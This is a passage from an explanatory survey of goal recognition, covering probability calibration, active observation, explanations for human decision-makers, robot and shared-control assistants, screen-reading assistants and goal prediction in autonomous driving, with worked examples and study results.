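One remedy is to correct the probabilities after training, using predictions whose outcomes are known. If predictions stated at 0.95 came true 80% of the time, the system replaces 0.95 with 0.8. Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026), in *When to Act*, did this for devices that predict a person's next action to help with everyday activities. The original probabilities often didn't match how reliable the predictions were. The correction reduced the mismatch about tenfold without affecting accuracy. Their device then acts only if the corrected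 probability is high enough.

*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a system that shares control with a person and corrects its goal probabilities by *isotonic regression*. This method fits a non-decreasing curve from stated probabilities to observed success rates, so a higher stated probability never becomes a lower corrected one.

Both corrections depend on the people in the data. A stated 0.95 may be right on average across many households but too high for Alice if she changes her mind more often than most people.

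### Help that suits several goals

A robot can sometimes choose an action that helps with more than one possible goal. Suppose coffee has a probability of 0.6, juice has 0.4, and Alice is on the phone. Helping with coffee is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6, and helping with juice is worth −4.4. Clearing a space on the counter is worth perhaps 1 whichever drink she wants, so it is better than helping with either drink or doing nothing. Meanwhile, Alice's next action may raise one of the probabilities above 0.71.

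Similarly, when LookOut could not work out the day and time of a meeting from an email, it showed the calendar for the whole week instead of guessing an appointment. The user still had to choose the time, but was already looking at roughly the right part of the calendar. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly, because the user has to undo a precise guess that is wrong.

Sometimes the robot should prepare for a goal that is probably not the true one. Suppose Alice walks towards the fridge and the oven, which stand side by side, and she doesn't know that the oven door is hot. The robot assigns a probability of 0.95 to the fridge and 0.05 to the oven. A spoken warning carries a penalty of 1 point and a burn carries a penalty of 40. Saying nothing has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 40 = 2, which is more than the penalty for a warning, so the robot should warn her. It can still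 prepare to help with the milk.

Under a strict worst-case rule, the robot would give the warning even if the probability that the oven was the goal were one in a million. Designers who use such a rule therefore have to decide which goals are plausible enough to count. Expected value provides a cut-off, here 1/40, or 0.025. However, using the cut-off reliably requires a good estimate of a small probability, and the robot would need hundreds of similar mornings to tell a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.03.

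### Paying for a better look

The recogniser can also gather better evidence before acting. Suppose Alice is still on the phone and coffee has a probability of 0.8. The robot can move to where it sees which cupboard she is facing, which indicates the right drink nine times in ten, but moving reduces its payoff by 0.5. If the view indicates coffee, the probability of coffee rises to 0.97 and the robot helps. If it indicates juice, the probability of juice is 0.69, just short of the 0.71 needed, and the robot waits. Looking first has an expected value of 0.72 × 4 − 0.02 × 10 − 0.5 = 2.18, compared with 1.2 for helping at once. Here 0.72 and 0.02 are the chances that the robot helps correctly and wrongly.

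Amato and Baisero named this problem in *Active Goal Recognition* (2019). They objected that existing methods assume the observer watches continuously, even though moving a camera or a robot uses resources and may take time from another task. In their model, the observer does best by balancing its own task with recognising the goal.

*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) studies an observer whose only task is to recognise the goal. In its first example, the observer can place one monitor on a map with two possible destinations, A and B. A cell on the way to both is a poor choice, even if the actor is almost certain to pass through it. A better cell is one that an actor going to A passes through 90% of the time and an actor going to B passes through 10% of the time. With equal priors, a signal from a monitor there raises the probability of A to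 0.9. The absence of a signal is just as informative, because it lowers the probability to 0.1.

Their recogniser keeps a probability for every combination of a goal and a position of the actor. At each step, it does the following:

1. It shifts the probabilities to allow for how an actor with each goal would probably have moved.
2. It updates them by Bayes' rule according to what it sees. An empty view counts against every position in view, and so against goals that would have brought the actor there.
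3. It adds up the probabilities over all positions to get the posterior for each goal.
4. It chooses its own next move by simulating possible futures, and prefers moves after which one goal is likely to stand out. The score is the sum of the squared goal probabilities, which is 0.5 for two equally probable goals and 0.82 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells with obstacles and three candidate goals. The observer could see up to five cells ahead. The actor chose its routes using costs that the observer did not know, so the routes often looked inefficient. The table shows how often the true goal had a probability above 0.5 when the actor arrived, with 50 problems in each column. "Near" means the actor started three cells from the observer, and "far" means seven cells on the small grid and ten on the large one.

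| Observer's behaviour | Small grid, near | Small grid, far | Large grid, near | Large grid, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Searches for the actor, then follows it | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Goes to the actor's most probable position | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Simulates possible futures | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

The first two observers used a version of Masters and Sardina's cost-difference method, which does not update when the observer looks and sees no agent. The last two used the combined probabilities of the agent's goal and position. When Zhang and colleagues gave both inference methods the same observations, the combined probabilities did better in every setting.

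The simulations were less successful. The simple rule of going to the most probable position did about as well or better in most settings, and twice as well when the actor was far away on the large grid. The simulations ran only about four steps ahead on that grid, so they rarely reached a future in which the observer saw the actor. The simple rule requires knowing that getting close to the actor is useful, which may not be true in other domains. Looking also had no downside for the observer except the time it took, so the results do not show when the observer should stop looking and act.

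### Explaining an inference to a person

When a person makes the final decision, the recogniser's probabilities are only advice. A coastguard officer who reads that a boat is 80% likely to be fishing illegally may want to know why before sending a ship. One way to answer is to find the observation that most changed the odds between two goals. The *weight of evidence* of an observation o for goal G₁ against goal G₂ is the logarithm of the ratio of its likelihoods:

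W = log [ P(o | G₁) / P(o | G₂) ]

A positive weight supports G₁, a negative weight supports G₂, and zero supports neither. In the first kitchen example, Alice reached for a mug first with probability 0.9 if she wanted coffee and 0.1 if she wanted juice, so that action's weight for coffee is ln 9, or 2.20. Opening the cupboard is equally probable under both goals, so its weight is zero. Reaching for the mug is therefore the better answer to "why coffee?", even if Alice opened the cupboard first.

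Adding the weights of all the observations to the logarithm of the prior odds gives the logarithm of the posterior odds, provided that each likelihood takes the earlier observations into account. The prior odds for coffee were 0.4 to 0.6, which have a logarithm of −0.41. Adding the weight of 2.20 gives 1.79, the logarithm of the six-to-one odds found earlier.

Alshehri, Miller and Vered (2023) built an explanation program on this idea in *Explainable Goal Recognition*. In their example, an actor on a grid could be going to destination 1, 2 or 3, and the first four moves fit all three equally well. The table shows the weights of the next four moves for destination 2, calculated from the example's probabilities.

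| Move | Weight against 1 | Running total against 1 | Weight against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth, right | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Sixth, right | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Seventh, right | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Eighth, up | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.18 |

The best answer to "why not 1?" is the fifth move, when the actor first turned away from destination 1. The best answer to "why not 3?" is the eighth, the only move that distinguishes 2 from 3. The program also runs a planner from just before each of these moves, so it can add that the actor would have gone up at the fifth move if the goal were 1, and right at the eighth if the goal were 3.

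For "why 2?", the program also picks the eighth move, but for a different reason. Alshehri and colleagues rank observations by the running total, not by each observation's own weight. The eighth move has the highest total, 0.85, although it added only 0.16 of that. The fifth move has the largest individual weight in favour of 2 over 1. The eighth move is still a sensible answer here, because it put destination 2 ahead of both alternatives. But ranking by running total favours recent actions whenever the evidence keeps supporting the same goal.

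### Do explanations help people decide?

Alshehri and colleagues first compared the program with three graduate students, who marked the most important moves in 15 scenarios from a version of Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. The program agreed fully with the students' majority choice in 11 scenarios for "why?" and 14 for "why not?". When the program and the students disagreed about "why?", the students had often picked the same move for both questions.

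Sixty people then watched six short clips of a Sokoban player and were asked which goal the player was pursuing. Everyone saw the recogniser's prediction, and half also saw an explanation. Those with explanations predicted the player's goals better (p = 0.05, the chance of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect). They also rated the recogniser as more reliable and safer, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how predictable they found it or how confident they were in it.

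The evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the explanations were compared only with giving no explanation, and any reasonable hint might have helped. The number of participants is also unclear. Alshehri and colleagues' abstract for the conference version gives 40 instead of 60. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024) reports what appears to be the same study with 65 valid responses and p = 0.03. The satisfaction scores are identical, so it is best not to count this as a second confirmation.

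The 2024 paper adds a harder test, with 280 participants and eight scenarios about possible illegal fishing. Participants saw a vessel's track on a map with prohibited and monitored areas. They rated how likely the vessel was to be heading for each of three ports and whether the Coast Guard should intercept it. One group worked without the recogniser, a second saw its predictions, and a third also saw the most important observations. A fourth saw those observations and what the vessel would have done if it had another goal, which is labelled "full explanation" in the table.

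| Measure | Predictions alone, compared with no recogniser | Full explanation, compared with predictions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the destination | Worse | Better |
| Deciding whether to send the Coast Guard | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Time taken | No significant difference | Longer |
| Trust in the recogniser | Not applicable | Higher |

People judged the vessel's destination less accurately when they saw predictions without an explanation than when they had no recogniser (p = 0.002). Alshehri and colleagues attribute this to people accepting wrong predictions too readily. The full explanation offset this harm, but its advantage over having no recogniser was not significant (p = 0.1). The shorter explanation, which left out what the vessel would otherwise have done, made people more likely to follow the recogniser when it was wrong.

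The four groups scored almost the same on the Coast Guard decision (p = 0.98). Alshehri and colleagues suggest that the task was too demanding or that some participants were not engaged. The full explanation raised trust on all four measures but did not improve the Coast Guard decision, which mattered most. The study recruited its participants online, so the results may not apply to trained officers.

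An explanation can also include evidence against the prediction. In *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer*, da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 141 people who judged which of six missions a team of planetary rovers was carrying out. A basic explanation gave the observations that had most raised the probability of the top missions. A critique added any observations that did not fit those missions, such as a rover driving to a place that neither of the top two required.

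When the recogniser was right or partly right, critiques led people to rate the correct missions higher than they had after seeing only the prediction. For example, when the predictions were right, the average rating rose from 5.09 to 5.56 on a seven-point scale. When the predictions were wrong, critiques made no significant difference, and in one group the average stayed at 4.23. Critiques also did not lower the ratings of incorrect missions. People who saw both kinds of explanation still preferred the critiques on five of six measures, including how well they helped in judging when to trust the recogniser. Therefore, da Silva Ferreira and colleagues question studies that evaluate explanations only by asking people what they think of them.

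## Uses in collaboration: robots, shared control and software assistants

An assistant has to infer a person's goal while the person is still working towards it. A correct inference saves little time if it comes late, and a wrong one made early may waste more time than a correct one would have saved. Researchers therefore usually measure how much an assistant helps. They less often measure whether people want the help.

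| Use | Actor | What the machine observes | What it decides | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot teammate | A person doing a shared task | Objects picked up, hand movements | What to fetch, where to work | Task time, idle time, collisions |
| Shared control | A person steering a robot arm | Joystick commands, the arm's position | How to move the arm | Task time, joystick input, preference |
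| Screen assistant | A person using a phone or computer | Screens, taps and typing | What to suggest or do next | Match with human descriptions, false suggestions, completed tasks |
| Household helper, in simulation | A person or program doing chores | Actions, the state of the home | What to fetch | Time saved |

### Robots working beside people

Pike, the program behind Alice's breakfast robot, starts from a plan for the whole team, in which Alice makes some choices and the robot makes others. Before anyone acts, Pike works out which actions supply what other actions need. For example, only "get glass" supplies the glass needed to pour juice, so if Alice gets a mug instead, Pike infers that she wants coffee. Coffee needs grounds, which only the robot can fetch, so the robot fetches them. Pike uses the same check to infer Alice's goal and to choose the robot's action.

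The robot can also use accidents to infer what a person will do. In an example from Levine and Williams, Alice has picked up a glass, so she still has time for either a bagel or cereal. Then her cat knocks over the toaster and breaks it. She can no longer toast a bagel, so the robot infers that she will have cereal.

*Concurrent Plan Recognition and Execution for Human-Robot Teams* (Levine and Williams, 2014) demonstrated the drinks half of this breakfast with a real robot arm. A camera system tracked the mug, the glass, the coffee grounds and the juice. If the mug moved and the robot had not moved it, the system inferred that the person had picked it up, and the arm offered the grounds. In a later demonstration, a person and several robots assembled part of an aircraft wing. One robot fetched a fastener if the person picked up the pliers, and the pliers if the person picked up a fastener.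 Both teams finished their tasks with little noticeable delay. The demonstrations show that the method runs on real robots, but they had no comparison group, so they don't show that people work better with it.

In simulation, Levine and Williams compared Pike with a program that guessed all the person's choices before the start and replanned after each wrong guess. Over 2,000 artificial problems, Pike finished 13.4% faster on average. Most of the gain came from not having to undo mistakes, such as putting down the coffee grounds before picking up the juice. If undoing a mistake took no time, the gain would be only 2.2%. The other program was also a weak baseline, because it guessed before seeing any actions, while Pike could wait for each of the person's choices before making a matching one.

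Pike can only help with what is in its plan. If Alice does something else, Pike detects the failure at once but cannot adapt. Levine and Williams describe two more flexible systems by other researchers. One merges the probabilities of the possible goals into a single estimated goal, then uses a planner to work out the robot's response. The other asks the person to confirm the inferred goal, then agrees with them on a separate subtask for the robot.

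*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which a person wrapped gift boxes while a robot stamped them, and the two had to avoid working on the same box at once. If the person's hand was moving towards two neighbouring boxes, the robot started on the others without waiting to find out which of the two the person wanted.

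Participants spent less time idle and less time in collision with the robot that reacted to uncertainty about their goal than with one that first predicted a single goal and then acted on it. But the results for total task time were mixed. Once the second robot was confident of the goal, it could use a better motion planner and move faster.

### Sharing control of an arm or wheelchair

Some people with limited movement use a joystick to control a robot arm or a wheelchair. An arm can move in more ways than a joystick can, so the user has to keep switching between modes. With the arm that Javdani and colleagues used for feeding, a two-axis joystick needed three modes. If the robot can infer which piece of food the user wants, it can take over some of this work.

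A common method is *blending*, which mixes the user's command with the machine's own:

movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × machine's command

The machine predicts one target and computes the command that would reach it. The weight α rises with the machine's confidence in that prediction. If two targets are equally probable, α is zero and the user gets no help.

Blending can also combine two safe commands into a dangerous one. Suppose a wheelchair user steers to the left of a pillar while the machine steers to the right. The average of the two commands leads straight into the pillar.

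Javdani and colleagues instead choose the movement that leaves the lowest expected cost, averaged over all the possible targets:

expected cost of movement a = Σ P(G) × (cost of a + remaining cost to G after a)

Suppose a robot hand is 40 cm in front of a row of food, with one piece 10 cm to the left of the point straight ahead and another 10 cm to the right. The hand can move 20 cm in any direction. Every move is the same length, so only the remaining distance matters.

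| Movement | Remaining distance to left piece | Remaining distance to right piece | Average at equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 22.4 cm | 22.4 cm | 22.4 cm |
| Directly towards the left piece | 21.2 cm | 25.4 cm | 23.3 cm |
| None | 41.2 cm | 41.2 cm | 41.2 cm |

Moving straight ahead is best, even though the machine has no information about which piece the user wants. Moving directly to the left becomes better only when the probability that the user wants the left piece is above about 0.73. If the hand were already midway between the two pieces, moving towards one would move it the same distance away from the other, so no movement would help on average and the machine should leave the choice to the user.

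Computing the exact best movement is impractical because the calculation would have to account for everything the machine might learn later. Javdani and colleagues use a shortcut called *hindsight optimisation*, which evaluates each movement as if the true target would become known immediately afterwards. This makes the calculation fast and means the machine never works against the user just to find out what they want.

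In the feeding experiment, a method that waited for a confident prediction helped only 31% of the time on average, and first reached its confidence threshold after 29.4 seconds. The new method helped from the start by turning the fork the right way and moving it towards all the food. Users said this help was the most useful because positioning the fork took them the longest.

With the new method, users finished faster and used less joystick input in both the feeding task and a simpler grasping task. They preferred the method for feeding but showed no significant preference for grasping. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) had set out to test in a grasping study whether users would be faster, use less input and prefer the method. The 2017 grasping results support only the first two hypotheses.

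One possible reason is that help is less useful on easy tasks, while the user still gives up some control. Javdani and colleagues cite earlier research in which users often preferred more control even though the automatic system did the task well. So a shorter task time does not by itself show that an assistant is better for its user.

The method assumes that the user has one goal and does not change it, even in response to the help. It also needs accurate probabilities, because an overconfident machine would turn towards one piece of food too early. The 2026 shared-control system addresses this by correcting its goal probabilities with isotonic regression.

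### Inferring goals from screens

In 1998, Horvitz and colleagues described Lumiere, a Microsoft research project that used Bayesian networks to infer from a person's actions in Excel what help they needed. Some of this work went into the Office Assistant in Office 97, the animated paper clip that many users found intrusive.

Lumiere chose from a list of needs written by its designers, whereas recent systems generate a description of the user's goal. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Efros and Caduri, 2024) defined the task as describing in detail what a user was trying to do, given the sequence of screens and actions. Berkovitch and colleagues used datasets meant for training software to follow instructions, which contained recordings of people following written instructions on websites and Android phones. They reversed the task, using the recording as the input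 and the instruction as the correct answer. The Gemini and GPT models they tested did worse than people.

Such recordings may contain private messages or bank details, so it would be safer to process them on the user's own device. That requires a small model, and small models have trouble with long recordings. In September 2025, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, divided the task into two stages:

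1. A small model summarises each step from the screenshot and the action, using the steps just before and after it as context. It lists what matters on the screen and what the user did. It also writes any guesses about the user's goal in a separate field, which the program deletes.
2. A second small model reads all the summaries and states the goal in a sentence. Cohen and colleagues trained it on recordings with known goals, after removing from each goal any detail that the summaries did not contain. Otherwise the model would have learned to invent details.

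An answer is scored by splitting it and the reference description into separate facts. Suppose the reference is "book a flight to Los Angeles on Friday" and the answer is "book the cheapest flight to Los Angeles". Each contains three facts and they share two, so precision, recall and the F1 score that combines them are all 2/3. The table shows the F1 scores on websites and phones.

| Method | Websites | Phones |
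|---|---|---|
| Small model, prompted with the whole recording | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Small model, trained on whole recordings | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Small model, two stages | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Large model, prompted with the whole recording | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The small model was Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B and the large one was Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The two-stage method also helped a different small model, which suggests that the gain does not depend on one model's weaknesses. The method used two to three times as much computation as running the small model in one stage, but the large model cost over 30 times as much per token.

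Cohen and colleagues checked 20 of the two-stage answers by hand. The most common error, in eight cases, was that the second stage left out an important detail that was in the summaries. In six cases the first stage misread the screen or the action, and in another six it missed a detail such as the destination on a travel site. Four answers included invented details. Some answers had more than one kind of error.

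### Why the scores are hard to interpret

In the study by Berkovitch and colleagues, different people's descriptions of the same recording matched for only 80% of website recordings and 76% of phone recordings. The screens can look the same whether someone chooses a flight for its low price or its convenient departure time. Even a model that always gave a description a sensible person might give would disagree with another person's description about a fifth of the time. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest treating human agreement as a practical upper limit. This limit applies to the share of matching descriptions, so it can't be compared directly with an F1 score of 0.75.

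The written instructions are also imperfect as a reference. One person was told to delete all emails from a certain sender, but there were none, so the recording doesn't show that the goal was to delete anything. Cohen and colleagues had experts write new descriptions for 100 phone recordings. The two-stage method scored 0.70 against these descriptions, up from 0.60 against the written instructions.

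But this higher score measures agreement with the experts' descriptions of what an observer could infer, not with the original instruction, which was what the user wanted to do. An assistant that matches the experts interprets the screens well, but it would still fail to recognize that the user wanted to delete those emails.

### Suggesting what the user will want next

Describing a finished task doesn't save the user any time. *PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can propose what the user will want next. For example, if two friends discuss a meal in a chat, the assistant might offer to book the restaurant and add the date to the calendar.

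The test, released in March 2026, has 100 recordings from phones and computers, with about 32 screenshots each. Most recordings mix several tasks with aimless browsing. Some contain only aimless browsing, and for those the right response is to suggest nothing. Each recording comes with three user profiles, because the same housing search might call for different suggestions to a student and a wealthy buyer. Three people wrote down the goals they inferred, and Chai and colleagues kept those that at least two of the three had named.

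The final score multiplies the average F1 score by a score for restraint:

restraint = 1 / (1 + ln(1 + false suggestions per aimless recording))

The restraint score is 1 with no false suggestions and 0.59 with one per recording. The table includes the number of false suggestions that each reported score implies.

| Who made the suggestions | F1 | Restraint | False suggestions per aimless recording | Final score |
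|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 8.0 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with memory | 0.55 | 0.44 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| Seed-1.8 with memory | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 90.4 |

"With memory" means the model kept a list of the user's unfinished tasks. At each screen it could add a task, return to one, update one or do nothing, and it deleted tasks the user seemed to have abandoned. The list helped all four models tested, but the best final score was still less than a third of the human score.

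The models were good at finding real goals. GPT-5.2 with memory found 85% of them, and people found 90%. But only about half of the model's suggestions were right. When Chai and colleagues removed the aimless screens from recordings that contained goals, its precision rose from 51% to 92%, so its main mistake was treating aimless browsing as evidence of a goal. People were far better at ignoring such browsing, though they took 15 to 20 times as long as the models.

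Although people often disagree about recordings, the human score is high, probably in part because the reference answers include only goals that a majority had named, which removes many of the disputed cases.

In *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, September 2026), the assistant also carries out its suggestion. The dataset contains 72,511 user goals and over 700,000 actions in 52 phone apps. Only 13,149 of the goals came from real users, 90 people who stated what they were doing when they switched apps. Language models generated the rest, and a program carried them out on simulated phones. All the test data came from the real users.

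The assistant first divides the stream of actions into separate tasks and describes each one. After training, the best models divided the stream perfectly. This may have been fairly easy, because the users stated their goals when they switched apps, so a switch usually marked the boundary between tasks. The descriptions were much less exact. Their similarity to the users' own statements was about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same. Most of the poor matches that Yan and colleagues examined were too general or lacked details. Predicting the next goal was even harder, and the best model chose the right category 54% of the time.

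When the assistant had to interpret past actions, predict the user's goal and complete the task, it succeeded in 22.7% of cases. When it was given the user's true goal, it succeeded in 47.6%. Better prediction could therefore roughly double the success rate, but more than half of the tasks would still fail because the assistant could not carry them out.

Yan and colleagues also had the assistant rate its confidence in each suggestion and drop any rated below 0.60, which raised the success rate of the remaining suggestions. They did not test whether users found the suggestions useful or well timed. The assistant showed a suggestion when the user woke the phone, and it asked for confirmation before acting, so the tests do not show when it should interrupt.

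### Training a model to help

Bayesian inverse planning can track several possible goals at once, but it is often too slow to guide an assistant in real time. Language models are faster, but they tend to settle on one goal too early or keep switching between goals. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a small language model to do the Bayesian calculation in a single step.

After each action, the model lists several possible goals and gives each a probability, q. Nobody tells it the true goal. Instead, a planner or another language model estimates how probable the observed actions would be under each proposed goal, and the training program calculates a reward:

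reward = Σ q × log(likelihood × prior) − Σ q × log q

The first part rewards goals that explain the actions and are plausible to begin with. The second part, called *entropy*, rewards spreading the probability over several goals. The correct posterior gets the highest combined reward.

The first kitchen example shows why. When Alice reached for a mug, the prior times the likelihood was 0.36 for coffee and 0.06 for juice.

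| Probability the model gives coffee | First part only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.92 | −1.22 |
| 0.86 | −1.27 | −0.87 |
| 1.00 | −1.02 | −1.02 |

The full reward is highest at 0.86, the probability given by Bayes' rule. Without the entropy term, the reward would be highest when the model put all its probability on one answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated household, where a helper watched someone do chores and fetched things for them. The table shows how much faster the chores went with the helper.

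| Model inferring the goal | Time saved |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained for this task | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with MindZero | 19.1% |
| The same, without the entropy part | 5.2% |
| The same, with only one goal at a time | 10.3% |

The last two rows support the case for keeping several goals open. The same training made much less difference to a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, which saved only 4.3%. In a simpler grid world, the trained models saved 23% to 25%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash saved no time because their predictions changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up.

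Twelve people then did four of the household tasks in the simulator. The untrained small model saved them 2.6% of their time, the trained one 19.7% and Gemini-3-Flash 23.4%. The difference between the last two was not significant, but with only 12 participants the study could easily have missed a real difference. The results do show that the training carried over from simulated actors to real people. They cover only speed, so they don't show whether the participants liked the help. A physical robot would also have to cope with dropped objects and people in its way.

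### Control and privacy

One objection to all these systems is that help based on a guess takes away some of the person's control. For example, if the breakfast robot fetched the juice first, Alice could no longer make coffee, because she wouldn't have the grounds. The 2014 version of Pike could make such choices for her, because it committed to a choice as long as at least one plan for making breakfast could still succeed, even if that ruled out the breakfast she wanted.

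Asking about the goal before acting also has drawbacks. Javdani and colleagues note that some goals are hard to put into words, such as exactly where to place an object or how large a bite of food should be. They also cite evidence that having to state every goal makes collaboration less effective. The rule for choosing between acting and asking can take these drawbacks into account, provided that it also counts the user's loss of control as a drawback.

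A system can also help while leaving the choice of goal to the user. The feeding robot moves towards all the food until the user's commands favour one piece, and the phone assistant waits for confirmation before it acts. Confirmation protects users only if they read the suggestions, and they have good reason to stop reading them if the assistant makes several false ones per recording.

Javdani and colleagues report that Gombolay and colleagues found in 2014 that people would let a robot make decisions if the team then worked together more smoothly. In 2017, Gombolay's group found that people were less aware of what was going on when the machine assigned the goals, which may make them less able to notice and correct a wrong inference.

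Other robots steer people towards goals that the robot rates as better. Even a gentle nudge makes later inferences harder to trust. If the robot puts the coffee grounds in front of Alice, she may settle for coffee although she wanted juice. A recogniser that ignores the robot's influence would treat her choice as evidence that she prefers coffee, and raise its prior for coffee the next morning.

A screen assistant intrudes on privacy whether or not its help is any good, because it has to read everything on the screen to find the few moments that matter. In the restaurant example, it also reads the messages of a friend who may never have agreed to this. The profiles in PIRA-Bench include users' financial circumstances, and Zhang and colleagues warn that systems that infer goals more accurately could be misused for manipulation, surveillance or profiling.

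The 90 phone users in the Act2Intention study agreed to be recorded, knowing that the purpose was to infer their intentions, and the manufacturer anonymised the data before sharing it. An assistant in daily use could not work from anonymous data, because it has to know whose phone it is on. Yan and colleagues suggest using smaller models on the phone and blacking out sensitive parts of screenshots before anything leaves it. Running the whole assistant on the phone, as Cohen and colleagues intend, would avoid sending the screens to a company's servers. But the phone would still hold a record of the user's activities, accessible to anyone who can unlock it, unless the assistant deletes its summaries after use.

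## Uses where mistakes are costly: driving, security and care

Mistakes in goal recognition are harder to undo in driving, security and care than when a household robot fetches the wrong drink. A wrong inference may cause a car crash, a wrongful search of a traveller or a second dose of medicine for a patient. Anyone judging a recogniser in these fields has to consider its rare errors as well as its average accuracy, and whether the evidence comes from simulation, recorded data or real use.

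### Planning around another driver's exit

A car waiting to enter a roundabout can go sooner if it knows that an approaching car is about to leave. Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, describe IGP2, a system that infers the other car's exit by inverse planning and uses the result to choose its own manoeuvre. It lists the exits the other car can reach and does the following for each one:

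1. It plans the best route to that exit from the place where it first saw the car.
2. It plans the best way to finish from the car's current position, and joins this to the path the car has already taken.
3. It scores both routes by a reward that depends on driving time, smoothness, sharpness of curves and distance to the vehicle in front.
4. It sets the likelihood to exp(β × (reward of the second route − reward of the first)), with β = 1.

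This formula also uses the cost difference, but without the "1 +". Suppose a car on the roundabout moves to the outer lane and slows down. If this is ideal for a car taking the south exit but loses 1.5 points of reward for a car going on to the east, the likelihoods are 1 and 0.22. With equal priors, the probability that the car is taking the south exit is 0.82.

IGP2 then chooses a manoeuvre using Monte Carlo tree search, which runs 30 short simulations. Each simulation draws a goal for the other car at random from the posterior, so the car leaves at the south exit in about 25 of them and carries on in about five. IGP2 tests its own possible manoeuvres in these simulations, gives any collision a score of −1, and picks the manoeuvre with the best score. The search tests manoeuvres that have scored well so far more often, but still tries the others.

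Albrecht and colleagues tested IGP2 in four simulated situations, with 100 random variations of each. The table shows average driving times in seconds.

| Situation | IGP2 | Using only the most probable goal | Assuming others keep their speed | Always giving way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead is about to exit | 5.97 | 5.99 | 6.04 | 6.01 |
| Joining a road at a junction | 7.24 | 7.23 | 9.80 | 12.89 |
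| Entering a roundabout | 8.54 | 8.36 | 10.49 | 10.90 |
| Merging into a queue | 10.83 | 10.40 | 12.83 | 16.78 |

At the junction, an approaching car slows down and stops. A driver going straight on would have no reason to do that, so IGP2 infers that the car is waiting to turn across the traffic, then uses the gap. In the queue, a car stops short of the vehicles ahead. IGP2 adds "stop here" to that car's candidate goals, infers that the driver is leaving a space, and merges.

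Using only the most probable goal was slightly faster but riskier. Albrecht and colleagues changed the last two situations so that the other car slowed down as expected, then suddenly accelerated straight on. The version that used one goal crashed in 2% to 3% of these runs, while the full version never crashed. If each situation was run 100 times, as in the main test, that would be only two or three crashes per situation, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

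IGP2 also completed all 20 routes through two simulated towns. A version that looked only one manoeuvre ahead completed none, because it kept taking wrong turns. These results probably overstate how well the method would work on real roads, since the simulated drivers chose from the same list of manoeuvres that IGP2 used to interpret their actions, while real drivers straddle lanes, hesitate and forget to slow down.

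### Predictions that a program can check

IGP2 did less well on recordings of real traffic. In *GRIT*, Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021) found it too slow to run in real time. In 1% to 10% of samples, depending on the site, IGP2 found no plan for reaching the true exit, so it gave that exit a probability of zero.

Their own system, GRIT, replaces the planning with decision trees. A tree is a short series of questions about a car, such as whether it is in the correct lane for an exit and how it is angled. The likelihood starts at 0.5, and each answer multiplies it by a weight learned from data. At one junction, being in the correct lane for going straight on multiplies the likelihood by 1.97. If the car is also angled more than about 3 degrees to the left, the next weight is 0.30, which brings the likelihood of going straight on to about 0.29.

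Brewitt and colleagues tested GRIT on drone recordings of three German junctions and a roundabout. A recurrent neural network was the most accurate method overall, but GRIT was about as accurate at two sites and only slightly less accurate at the other two. GRIT also beat IGP2. Both GRIT and the network were fast enough for real-time use.

GRIT's main advantage over the network is that a program can prove whether it always follows a stated rule. Brewitt and colleagues translated the trees into logic and ran a solver, which searches for any input that would break the rule. If none exists, the rule holds in every situation the tree can represent, including ones absent from the recordings. Each check took about 65 milliseconds per tree.

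| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| At one junction, a car in the left-turn lane is most likely to turn left | Proved |
| At the same junction, a car in the straight-on lane is most likely to go straight on | Failed |
| For that car, going straight on always has a probability above 0.2 | Proved |
| At the same junction, the leading goal never becomes less probable as the car gets closer | Failed |
| At all sites, being in the correct lane for a goal never lowers its likelihood | Proved for 43 of 47 trees |
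| At all sites, if a car has stopped, an oncoming car never lowers the likelihood of a goal that requires crossing the oncoming lane | Proved for 44 of 47 trees |

When a rule fails, the solver gives a counterexample. For the second rule, it found a stationary car in the straight-on lane to which GRIT gave a 0.80 probability of turning left. Brewitt and colleagues consider this reasonable because the car was angled to the left and slowing down. However, the angle was less than 2 degrees, and another car had stopped 33 metres ahead, which could also explain the stop. It is also odd that the car is decelerating while stationary. The solver looks for any combination of inputs that breaks the rule, so some failures may involve situations that rarely arise on a road.

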